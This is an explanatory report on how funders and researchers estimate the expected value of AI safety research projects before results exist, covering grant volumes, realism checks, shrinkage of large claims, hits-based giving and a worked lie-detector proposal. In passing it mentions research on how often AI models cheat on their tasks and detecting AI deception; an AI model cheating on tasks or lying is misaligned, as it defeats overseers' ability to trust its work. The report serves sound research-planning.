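# How to judge the expected value of a research project before results exist

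## Deciding on research before there are results

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Someone has to decide whether a project deserves money, a mentor's attention or a year of a researcher's life before anyone knows what it will find. In this report, an *evaluator* is anyone who makes that decision: staff at charitable funds, people who run training fellowships, senior researchers choosing whom to mentor, and researchers choosing their own next problem.

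Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career profile from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that donors gave around $9 million to AI safety work in 2017. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower total for 2025, $351 million, probably because it counts only technical safety, security and field-building. Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the profile's author used to work there. These ties are a reason to discount the profile's enthusiasm for the job, but less of a reason to doubt its unflattering description of how grantmakers work.

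AI safety grants vary widely in size. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest whose figures are partly guesses, lists 226 grants from Coefficient in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million, and 234 from Manifund, an open online platform, averaging about $26,000. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate such grants. He spent twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. If it is roughly right, a billion dollars a year would be $17 million to $33 million per grantmaker.

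Fellowships also have far more applicants than places. MATS pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced ones, and its *Stream–applicant matching* (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants for some 120 places in summer 2026, or about 18 per place. Around 100 mentors had a say in who was accepted. A researcher choosing her own next problem makes the same kind of bet, but she can't spread the risk across two hundred projects a year, as a large fund can, because she works on only one or two.

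### What evaluators have to go on

Applicants don't have to provide much, at least at the start. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research with roughly $40 million behind it, began with a 300-word expression of interest. For small grants, some further detail on plans and budget plus a short video call would usually be enough for a decision. Coefficient's 2026 call for people to found new organisations works in much the same way, though the grants start at $200,000. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that promising candidates send a proposal covering their track record, capabilities and vision, then have a short pitch meeting, and that especially strong candidates may go straight to the meeting. MATS asks for more from the people it is serious about. Its general application takes one to two hours, after which mentors rank candidates,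 often using interviews and work tests, but MATS contacts references for only some of them.

Time is the tighter limit. Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, are supposed to spend 30 hours on a funding round. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a four-time evaluator, reports that the 2026 round had over 200 applications even after a first filter. That averages about nine minutes per application, though evaluators skim most and study a few closely. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by another 2026 evaluator, describes a request to spend one hour glancing at some 150 to 200 applications and scoring each from 0 to 4, or 18 to 24 seconds per application, though its author concedes that the example is cherry-picked. Mowshowitz spent well over 30 hours, sometimes several times that, and still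 felt he had too little time.

Large funders have also been making decisions faster. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and the funder recently approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also makes grants, had so little capacity to evaluate candidates that it instead limited its *Grantmaking* programme to researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record.

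The material is also slanted. In *Lightcone Commons*, which launches a new funding platform, Oliver Habryka (2026) complains that applicants have every reason to pitch themselves aggressively and that information about them is scattered. Habryka suggests that donors who want to read the applications themselves, rather than rely on evaluators, set aside about 50 hours for a single round. Good evaluators correct for the slant by talking to former colleagues and neutral experts, which takes up more of their already limited time. As Sophie Kim (2026) points out in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, they also have to judge both whether the project matters and whether this applicant can carry it out.

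According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers decide mostly by some mix of "personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with your peers" and the outcomes of similar past grants. Rough calculations help with sub-problems, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will pass Congress, but they seldom decide the grant. Coefficient sets a numerical bar for its global health grants, where it wants each dollar to do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year, but it doesn't apply that bar to AI safety. One grantmaker described his work as looking for the information that would make him say no fastest, so he could move on to stronger proposals.

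Some funds score applications numerically. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, one evaluator writes up each application and scores it from −5 to +5, others add their own scores, and the fund pays out if the average clears a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. This score reflects how much the evaluators like a project. It doesn't include separate estimates of the two things that matter most, how likely the project is to work and how much success would be worth.

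### Expected value and the two ways to be wrong

To get a project's expected value, multiply each of its possible results by the probability of that result and add up the products:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose two projects cost the same. The safe one has a 60% chance of a result worth 1 unit and otherwise yields nothing. The other is a long shot, with a 2% chance of a result worth 100 units.

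| Project | Chance of success | Value of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Long shot, if the 2% is right | 2% | 100 | 2.0 |
| Long shot, if the true chance is 0.2% | 0.2% | 100 | 0.2 |

At the first estimate of a 2% chance of success, the long shot is worth more than three safe projects. If that estimate is ten times too high, the chance is 0.2% and the long shot is worth a third of one safe project. The ranking flips at 0.6%, but both 2% and 0.2% feel "very unlikely" to someone reading a proposal.

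Nobody can directly measure the probability that a project will succeed. Evaluators can consult the base rate, which is how often projects of the same kind have succeeded in the past, but it helps less when successes are rare. Suppose an evaluator found 100 comparable long shots and all of them had failed. If each had a 2% chance of success, all 100 would fail about 13% of the time; if each had a 0.2% chance, they would all fail about 82% of the time. The record would favour the lower figure by about six to one, which is decent evidence but not proof, and a young field rarely has 100 comparable finished projects. So evaluators turn to indirect signs: whether the plan looks feasible, who is behind it, and what people they trust think of it.

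The value of success is a guess too. If the chance of success stays at 2%, cutting that value from 100 to 30 makes the long shot's expected value equal to the safe project's. Some results also have negative value. ARM Fund tries to screen out work that might speed up AI progress or make dangerous systems seem safe. If the original long shot also had a 5% chance of harm worth −30, its expected value would drop from 2.0 to 0.5.

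Many funders think research results are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects produce most of the total value. A favourite example at Coefficient is MATS. Hazell quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, who recalls that the first grant, $250,000 in 2019, went to a side project by some students that had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. The example shows that a very good grant can look minor when the funder makes it, but it isn't evidence of how the other grants did, because the funder picked it out afterwards.

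An evaluator can fund a project that fails, which wastes the grant, or reject one that would have been worth its cost, which loses everything the project would have produced. In a heavy-tailed field, that loss can be many times the grant. Wrongful rejections also usually leave no evidence unless another funder supports the project, whereas failed projects at least produce disappointing reports. Rejecting a good proposal is not a mistake if the money would achieve more elsewhere, and Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning some down to concentrate on better ones. But Hazell regularly saw proposals that plausibly cleared Coefficient's bar get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

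People disagree about how much scrutiny a proposal needs. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, argued that for each grantmaker Coefficient fails to hire, tens of millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. This puzzled the writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes served as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators there direct millions of dollars after a month or two, on the common-sense view that certain organisations seem good and short of money. Alexander reasoned that if this works, Coefficient could do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop. Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient sometimes knows things about a grantee that would put off a better-informed evaluator, and that much of its staff time goes into creating new projects, which takes far longer than judging applications. Both could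 be right, and a good record of which grants succeeded would help a lot in settling the disagreement.

### Why finished projects teach so little

Muehlhauser says that Coefficient Giving has learned from watching its AI grants since 2015. But investors can look at revenue, and AI safety has no equivalent. Coefficient warns would-be founders about "limited feedback loops", experts who disagree on fundamental assumptions, and a goal that is nearly impossible to measure because success means that a catastrophe did not happen.

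How bad the problem is depends on the kind of research. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether AI systems could take over alignment research, the work of getting such systems to behave as intended. Some of that work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. A lot of the rest looks to Carlsmith like normal science, in which researchers run experiments, argue about how to interpret the results, and test their interpretations with more experiments. The questions are less clear-cut than whether a number went up, but people have a fairly strong record of answering them, as they do of checking mathematics.

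Conceptual research, by contrast, can't be checked with experiments or proofs. It includes working out how an AI system might come to do harm, clarifying what an "agent" is, and drawing up overall strategies for safety. People can only think and argue about these questions, and no answer turns up afterwards to show who was right. Carlsmith thinks humans have a pretty weak record at this kind of work, citing the stubborn disagreements in philosophy, futurism and politics. That is an impression rather than a measurement, but experts do still disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. Some think conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters, and others think it is basically irrelevant.

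The boundary moves over time. When Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 making AI systems safer by having them debate each other, the idea was conceptual because nobody could yet test it properly. More capable models have since made such ideas testable. Formal proofs fall on the checkable side, although the claim that a theorem's definitions capture what people care about does not.

An evaluator who backed a conceptual project five years ago may still not know whether it was worthwhile. Empirical projects are easier to judge, because other researchers can confirm that a monitoring technique catches misbehaviour in a test. But they can't confirm that it made a catastrophe less likely, which is the value that belongs in the expected-value calculation. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to fund whatever they can check. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy set a high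 bar for conceptual work on AI risk and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, and it acknowledged that its list of areas leaned towards those its evaluators knew. That may well be sensible for a team with limited time, but it is different from funding whatever has the highest expected value.

Carlsmith says that we can judge a piece of work directly or judge the process that produced it, and that the harder the work is to judge, the more we have to rely on the process. This applies to grants because no work exists before a project starts, so a funder can judge only the plan and the person proposing it.

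### Three rules of thumb

Evaluators cope by using rules of thumb, and the criteria of the ARM Fund include a version of each of the three most common.

An evaluator can reject projects that look unrealistic before studying their merits in detail. This realism check is a quick test of whether a project could do what it promises. ARM Fund prefers applicants who explain concretely how their work would reduce risk, though it sometimes funds vaguer cases. People agree that some filter is necessary when there are hundreds of applications, but they disagree about whether a few minutes' reading can separate a 2% chance of success from a 0.2% one, or whether it mostly removes ideas that sound strange.

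One way to judge a proposed project is by the track record of the people behind it, using their earlier work as evidence of what they will do next. A track record is easy to look up and hard to fake. Defenders and critics of this approach disagree about how much of a past success came from the researcher, how much came from luck or a well-funded laboratory, and how far any of it carries over to a new problem.

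Newcomers, meaning researchers with little or no earlier work in the field, deserve some allowance because they have had no chance to build a record, whether they are young or come from another field. ARM Fund is "very open" to applicants without AI safety experience if other signs suggest that they may do great work. It is much less clear which signs those are, or how generous the allowance can be before the harm from funding more weak applicants exceeds the benefit of rejecting fewer good ones.

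## The case for rejecting projects that look unrealistic

An evaluator with only a few minutes per application has to reject most of them without studying them. Dropping the unrealistic ones first makes sense because a project that can't do what it promises has little value, however important its topic, and a reader can often see this long before she can judge the rest of the proposal. But people use "unrealistic" for four different complaints, and only three of them are good reasons to reject a project.

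### What "unrealistic" can mean

A feature of a proposal is evidence against it if bad proposals have that feature more often than good ones do.

The strongest evidence against a project is that its goal contradicts a proof or a well-tested physical law. A physicist can reject plans for a perpetual-motion machine without reading further, for example. A belief that most experts share may not be certain enough to justify this.

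Sometimes a project's resources are far too small for its goal, as when three people promise to finish in a year what large laboratories have failed to do in ten. Small teams occasionally manage this, so the mismatch is weaker evidence against the project than a contradiction would be, but it is still good evidence.

A project can also be unrealistic because the work wouldn't lead to the promised benefit. The researchers might do everything they propose and still change nothing, for instance by building a better test for dangerous behaviour that no AI company has any reason to run.

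A project may also look unrealistic merely because the idea is unfamiliar. Most unfamiliar ideas fail, but if only 2 proposals in 100 are worthwhile, most familiar ideas fail too, and an evaluator can't tell how much the two failure rates differ from how strange a proposal feels. The best argument for giving unfamiliarity some weight is that somebody would probably have tried a good idea already. That argument is reasonable in an old, crowded field, but much less so in AI safety, which had very little money until recently. There is also some evidence that reviewers mark down novelty anyway, so an evaluator who finds a proposal weird should try to restate her objection as one of the other three complaints, and drop it if she can't.

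### The checks in use

The best-known checklist comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* consists of eight questions from George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977:

1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it today, and where does that fall short?
3. What is new in your approach, and why would it succeed?
4. Who cares?
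5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What mid-term and final "exams" would show success?

The Heilmeier Catechism is a list of questions that DARPA uses to evaluate every programme it considers. Comparing a project's cost and schedule with its goal can show that the planned resources are too small. The answers to "Who cares?" and to the question about midterm and final "exams" for measuring success can reveal a missing step between the work and its benefit. None of the questions is about whether the idea sounds odd, and the one about risks presupposes that there are some. DARPA's long use of the list doesn't show that it works, since nobody knows how the rejected programmes would have turned out.

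*Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, lists signs for deciding in ten minutes or less whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. Some signs are superficial. Aaronson estimates that checking whether the authors used TeX, the standard typesetting software, catches at least 60% of wrong claims. Other signs concern the substance, for example that the argument would also prove something false, or that it conflicts with a known impossibility result the authors never mention. Aaronson once spent four months proving an impossibility result, which later let him reject a paper or two without reading them.

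The sign Aaronson calls the slipperiest, though often the decisive one, is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. Suppose a friend in Boston blindfolds you, drives you around for twenty minutes and announces that you are in Beijing. You can see signs in Chinese and pagoda roofs, but you are probably in Chinatown, because you never crossed an ocean. People can disagree about whether a proof's techniques are too weak, though. One commenter thought that the celebrated proof of a fast method for recognising prime numbers would have shown three of the ten signs, including this one. Aaronson replied that he had seen a big new idea in it on first reading.

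In the comments he added another sign, that the authors never discuss what stopped earlier attempts. This amounts to testing whether a plan repeats a known failed idea, a test that alignment researchers use constantly but also argue about. Some think the field rejects ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when it should reject only those that are sure to fail. Others answer that a plan that fails at the first surprise someone thinks of will probably also fail at surprises nobody has thought of. That answer is good when the failure is an example of a broad class, but not when the critic has found only a single unlikely case.

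AI safety funders have their own version. In December 2020 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, took questions from the public, and one of them, Asya Bergal, listed her common reasons for saying no. Leaving aside obvious misfits, such as a local recycling charity, she mostly rejected projects because they wouldn't be valuable enough for the long-term future even if the applicants carried them out well. Less often, she doubted that they would carry them out well. Her more concrete reasons included these:

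- The question the applicant wants to answer isn't important.
- The approach is not a promising way to answer it.
- The applicant proposes a solution, but the real bottleneck is somewhere else.
- The intended audience won't receive the work well.
- The project needs exceptional execution, and neither a track record nor a trusted reference suggests that it will get it.
- The applicant's earlier research on similar topics doesn't seem very good.

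The first four are about missing steps between the work and the benefit, and the last two are about the people. The list doesn't include strangeness or a low chance of success. Another manager said in the same session that the fund was willing to back projects that would probably not work out. So a funder can apply a realism check and still fund long shots, as long as its staff distinguish projects that will probably fail from those that couldn't help even if they went to plan.

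### An invented proposal

Suppose two researchers ask for $150,000 to work for a year on a lie detector for AI systems. They plan to collect 4,000 lies told by one small AI model, use half to train a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and test it on the other half. The method comes from research on birdsong. They plan to use the detector to certify that future AI systems never deceive anyone.

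An evaluator could start by asking two of Heilmeier's questions, what the project is trying to do, in plain language, and how it will test for success. The project's goal is to guarantee that no AI system will ever lie. Its only proposed test is a score on 2,000 lies from one small model, and no score on that test could establish such a guarantee.

Next she looks for contradictions. A guarantee for every possible system contradicts Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can work out, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. The theorem counts against the promise of a universal certificate but not against lie detectors, because a method could still work on one particular model. A hurried evaluator could easily reject the whole project even though the theorem rules out only that one promise.

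Then she compares the methods with the goal. Even if the detector caught all 2,000 test lies, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 misses in a million lies. That estimate also assumes that a far more capable system lies in the same way as the small one. Aaronson would ask whether methods this limited could reach the goal.

She also checks whether a similar project has already failed. Suppose an earlier team built a similar detector that worked only on the topics in its training data. If the applicants don't mention it, she should expect theirs to fail the same way. If they explain what they would do differently, the earlier failure gives her little reason to reject the project.

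Bergal's list also includes the question of where the bottleneck is. A certificate matters only if some company would hold back a model that failed to get one, and the applicants haven't named any company that would.

The birdsong is what she will remember about the proposal the next day, and it tells her almost nothing.

The evaluator should reject the project as written. But the same two people could use the same money to measure how well a detector trained on one model's lies catches another model's, which is a modest question with a clear test of success. An evaluator with two minutes to spare would probably do better to suggest this than to read the next application.

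### What the filter saves and what it loses

Suppose 1,000 proposals arrive and 20 of them are worthwhile. A quick check passes 80% of the worthwhile ones and 30% of the rest. (These rates are invented. Real ones depend on how well experts can judge proposals at all.)

| | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile | Total | Share worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Pass the check | 16 | 294 | 310 | 5.2% |
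| Fail the check | 4 | 686 | 690 | 0.6% |

The check loses 4 good projects, a fifth of the total, but evaluators with limited time can still find more good projects by using it. If they have time to study 100 proposals properly and pick them at random from the original 1,000, they will find about 2 good ones. If they pick 100 from the 310 that passed, they will find about 5. They would find fewer good projects with the filter only if they had time to study more than 800 of the original proposals, and even then they could use the time left after studying the 310 to go back through the rejects.

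A check that responds only to unfamiliarity could look just as strict without improving the selection. If it passed 30% of good and bad proposals alike, 300 of 1,000 would remain, 6 of them worthwhile. That is still 2%, the same rate as choosing proposals at random.

In a heavy-tailed field, the 20 good projects also differ greatly in value, which the arithmetic above ignores. Suppose one is worth 100 units and the other 19 are worth 1 each, for a total of 119. If the best project looks odd and has only a 20% chance of passing, the check can still pass 80% of good projects on average, but it keeps only about 36 of the 119 units. Evaluators who then study 100 of the 310 survivors will find 11.5 units on average, compared with 11.9 from 100 proposals picked at random, so the filter no longer helps. The case for a realism check therefore depends more on whether it tends to reject the best projects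 than on how many good ones it rejects.

### Huge promises on thin evidence

Many AI safety proposals pass every check above and claim an enormous benefit, because preventing a catastrophe would be worth almost any sum. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against taking such claims at face value. He was arguing partly against people who said that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones to support at "any imaginable probability of success".

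If one restaurant has 3 reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 averaging 4.75, nearly everyone would trust the second more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate applied the same reasoning by adding 10 imaginary average reviews, at 3.66 stars each, to every beer's real ones. With that formula, the first restaurant scores 3.97 and the second 4.70. Statisticians use the term *shrinkage* for moving an estimate based on little evidence towards the average of its group.

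For projects, Karnofsky supposes that true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates a project's value at X, with an error whose standard deviation is s. Bayes's rule then gives an expected value of

X / (1 + s²)

If the estimate is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, then s is about as large as X, and the expected value becomes X / (1 + X²).

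| Claimed value X | Expected value if s = 1 | Expected value if s = X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 |

In the right-hand column, a bigger claim makes the project worth less, because when only a guess supports a claim, making it bigger adds more error than value. This is the reply to the familiar argument that even a 0.01% chance of being right about something huge is worth paying for.

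That result depends on assuming a bell curve, which describes a heavy-tailed field poorly. Karnofsky notes that the same method works on the logarithms of the values, which allows for much larger successes. If estimates on this scale err by as much as projects differ from each other, a claim of 100 times the typical project's value shrinks to 10 times, and a claim of 10,000 times shrinks to 100 times. The bigger claim still ranks higher even after these discounts. So the argument justifies discounting grand promises heavily, but it justifies ignoring them only for someone who thinks huge successes basically never happen.

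He also admits that choosing the comparison group is a judgement call. For a charity that treats intestinal worms, the group could be other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities. Evaluating an alignment proposal involves the same choice, and two evaluators with different groups in mind can disagree strongly without noticing why.

Ranking projects makes overestimates worse. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this *optimizer's curse* in 2006, and Luke Muehlhauser explains it in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Suppose several options are all worth 0, and their estimates are too high as often as they are too low. The highest estimate still tends to be too high. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 10 worthless options will seem worth about 1.5 on average, and the best-looking of 100 about 2.5. Coverage Critic (2019) points out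 that funders don't avoid this by comparing projects informally, since informal comparisons also involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

Shrinkage removes the curse if the comparison group is right. If it isn't, an evaluator can at least expect some disappointment from the top proposal on her list and check it most carefully. This matters most for long shots, because the most promising-looking ones will include many projects with a 0.2% chance of success that someone has estimated at 2%.

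### Is absurdity evidence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) criticizes the habit of dismissing ideas because they sound absurd. Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, accepts that the habit often works, since most objects don't fall upwards. It fails when a calculation should override it, as with a helium balloon, or when people ignore good but abstract evidence because the conclusion sounds silly. It also fails when the world comes to look very different, as it does after fifty years of technological change. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for telling investors that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic. Yudkowsky concludes that over the last few centuries, people who called ideas absurd predicted the future less well than they would have by saying "I don't know".

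But he adds that none of the century's absurd-sounding surprises broke the law of conservation of energy. This supports distinguishing ideas that contradict a physical law, such as a perpetual-motion machine, from those that are only unfamiliar, as radio once was.

In the best reply, a commenter pointed out that absurd-sounding things that later happened are a self-selected sample. A fair test would also count all the absurd-sounding predictions that came to nothing. The same commenter later noted that surface implausibility can be some evidence against an idea without ever justifying near-certainty that it is false, a distinction the argument fails to make.

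Suppose that calling something "absurd" means giving it a 1% chance. Under the standard logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, someone who says 1% will outscore someone who says 50% as long as fewer than about 15% of "absurd" things come true. Yudkowsky's claim therefore depends on how often they come true, which nobody in the discussion measured. A funder needs a more accurate estimate than one that merely outscores 50%. If 10% of "absurd" projects would succeed and each success is worth 100 units, treating the chance as 1% lowers a project's estimated value from 10 units to 1, and she will reject projects that she should have supported.

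In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander gives another defence of rejecting ideas that look absurd. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, mainly for being absurd. He could have calculated that it would cost ten times its budget, but that argument assumes that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else, and defending that assumption would require others. At some point everyone stops and trusts their judgement. This seems right, so evaluators can't give up absurdity judgements altogether. To check how good their judgements are, they can record predictions, as Alexander suggests. If things you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing ideas too early. He also suggests occasionally investigating in depth something that seems certain. For a funder, that could mean fully reviewing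 a few random rejects each round.

### How feasibility judgements go out of date

A project that is beyond a team's means one year can be feasible the next. Memory errors kept crashing Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Moving it to another programming language, Rust, would have prevented many of these crashes, but it meant rewriting 535,496 lines of code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, calls rewrites historically "a terrible idea" and estimates that this one would have taken three engineers about a year, with no other improvements in the meantime. He says that they would never have done it.

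Sumner rewrote Bun in Rust in 11 days with an unreleased Claude model, running up to 64 copies at once. Gergely Orosz puts the cost at $165,000 at list prices in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he had reasons to present the project favorably. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code, an Anthropic product, and found good evidence that it was running the Rust version of Bun. Orosz also lists conditions that many projects wouldn't meet, above all a very thorough set of automated tests and an engineer who knows the code extremely well.

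Sumner didn't expect the project to work either. He set aside a week to test it and tried 3 files before running the models on all 1,448. When a proposal looks too big for its budget but a trial would be cheap, funding the trial is often better than arguing about the budget. Funders should also treat "too much work for this team" as a temporary judgment, because a proposal that deserved rejection on those grounds in 2024 may deserve another look now.

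Experts have also been wrong about what they took to be known. The school method of multiplying two n-bit numbers takes about n² steps. Mathematicians believed for millennia that no method could be faster, until a 23-year-old student found one in 1960 (Murtagh, 2026, *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*). By 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven had reduced the number of steps to about n log n, which most experts thought was the limit. For million-bit numbers, that means roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

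In October 2026 OpenAI published several hundred AI-generated results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, listed multiplication in fewer than n log n steps among the highlights. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, called the bound "utterly ridiculous" and remarked that most of the other results had at least been "supposed to be true". He still took it seriously because OpenAI had a record of serious work, and after two weeks of study he thought it plausible. Gasarch (2026), in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*, reports that volunteers have since verified the algorithm with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

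Nobody had proved that n log n was the limit. People believed it partly because the formula looked neat enough to be the final answer. Experts were also overconfident in the other direction. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely sure that multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers should take only about n² steps. OpenAI has now proved that the true exponent is 9/4. An evaluator who hears that a goal is impossible should ask whether anyone has proved it, and exactly what they proved.

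Aaronson's signs worked poorly on the same batch of results, which included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of approximation. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the problem for years, and on first reading she found the paper horribly written. The citations were often irrelevant, and the paper relied on earlier work without explaining how to get around known impossibility results. A human paper like that would have deserved rejection, but this one came with a Lean proof, which is far better evidence that the result is correct than the quality of the writing.

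A feasible project may still not be useful. The new multiplication algorithm is what computer scientists call "galactic". *What AI math is like* (Buterin, 2026) explains that such algorithms are faster only on inputs too large to matter in practice. Rejecting a 2025 proposal to speed up everyday computing by beating n log n would so far have been the right decision, even if the reviewer wrongly believed that n log n could not be beaten.

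## The case for funding long shots

A realism check can work well on average and still reject the project that would have mattered most. Some funders worry about this enough to plan for most of their grants to fail.

### Hits-based giving

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky argued for discounting huge promises. Five years later, while leading Open Philanthropy, he described its approach as "hits-based giving", where a hit is a success big enough to make up for many failures. He said the funder would back work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough, and he suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails. He considered spending $1 million to prevent 500 deaths for certain no better than spending it on a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

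Historical examples support funding long shots. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, which by some accounts saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One success like these could make up for many failed grants.

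Karnofsky concluded that a funder should drop any rule that would have blocked the biggest successes, even if it sounds sensible. Strong evidence usually exists only where someone has already spent a lot of time and money, so a funder who insists on it will mostly support work that others have already started. A funder who defers to expert consensus will struggle to fund early work that might change that consensus. When many people have to agree, they tend to pick grants that are easy to defend, so Karnofsky wanted the person who knew a subject best to make most of the decisions about it. He also put less weight than usual on avoiding conflicts of interest, because the people whose judgement he valued most were often his friends.

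He still kept some safeguards. A funder should consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the best, and investigate more when the worst is bad. Someone involved must know the subject deeply. Other funders may have had a good reason to pass on an idea, and it is a bad sign if no expert agrees with it. Staff should disclose their relationships with applicants and look for the best counterarguments, especially from people outside their own circle.

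This fits his earlier scepticism better than it first seems. His 2011 formula shrinks a huge claim much less when the estimate behind it is careful, and deep knowledge is supposed to make it careful. Hits-based giving therefore takes a lot of work per grant. An evaluator with nine minutes per application isn't really doing it, because she would get the high failure rate without the knowledge meant to justify it.

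Another worry is that a funder who expects to fail can excuse any failure. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later no game had appeared. The grant's evaluator said this was the default outcome for such early-stage projects. That's a fair answer about one grant, but the fund could give it about every grant, so someone has to count the successes. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), Peter Wildeford proposed a study to count Open Philanthropy's successes and offered $1,500 to get it done.

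### What one wrongful rejection can cost

Suppose an evaluator is considering 20 worthwhile projects. Each costs 1 unit, and together they would produce 200 units of value. One project accounts for half of that, and the other 19 are worth about 5.3 units each. The evaluator wrongly rejects 2 of them.

| Projects wrongly rejected | Value lost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary projects | 10.5 | 5% |
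| Two picked at random (average) | 20 | 10% |
| The big project and an ordinary one | 105 | 53% |

A reviewer who judges 90% of proposals correctly in every round can still lose half the total value by rejecting the one project that holds it. If that project looks odd at the start, and she tends to reject odd-looking projects, she will make this mistake far more often than chance alone would explain.

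She still shouldn't fund every odd-looking project. Suppose the big project is in a group of odd-looking projects, the rest are worthless, and she can't tell which is which. If her money would otherwise sit unspent, funding the whole group is worthwhile as long as it has fewer than 100 projects. If she could instead fund more ordinary projects worth 5.3 units each, the limit drops to 19. So the case for long shots depends on how many worthless odd-looking projects there are for each valuable one, and on what else the money could fund. Nobody seems to have good figures for either in AI safety.

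A funder also has to back many long shots to be reasonably sure that one will succeed. If each has an independent 2% chance of success, it takes about 150 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. A researcher who tries ten in her career has an 82% chance that all of them fail.

### Ideas that look bad at first

Funders can avoid some of the duds by considering who is proposing the idea. Paul Graham (2021), co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, accepts in *Crazy New Ideas* that most implausible ideas are bad and safe to dismiss. He makes an exception when the person proposing one is a reasonable expert. She knows how the idea sounds and proposes it anyway, which suggests that she knows something her listeners don't. In that case the idea's implausibility is a reason for interest, because on average the ideas that seem craziest would have the biggest effect if they were right.

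Graham thinks that someone who bet on every implausible-sounding idea proposed by an expert would come out ahead. He argues that experts are so attached to current ways of thinking that they undervalue even their own new ideas, so the ones they do propose have passed a very strict filter. He recommends asking them questions instead of telling them the idea will never work.

He doubts that this applies much beyond maths, engineering and the hard sciences, and says that crazy-sounding ideas in politics are generally as bad as they sound. A lot of AI safety work is engineering, but his rule would not cover a proposal for a treaty. It is unclear whether it covers conceptual research, because people disagree about who the experts are. The filter might also weaken if funders took his advice. If experts hold back strange ideas partly for fear of looking foolish, funding such ideas would make them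 less embarrassing to propose, and an evaluator could infer less from hearing one.

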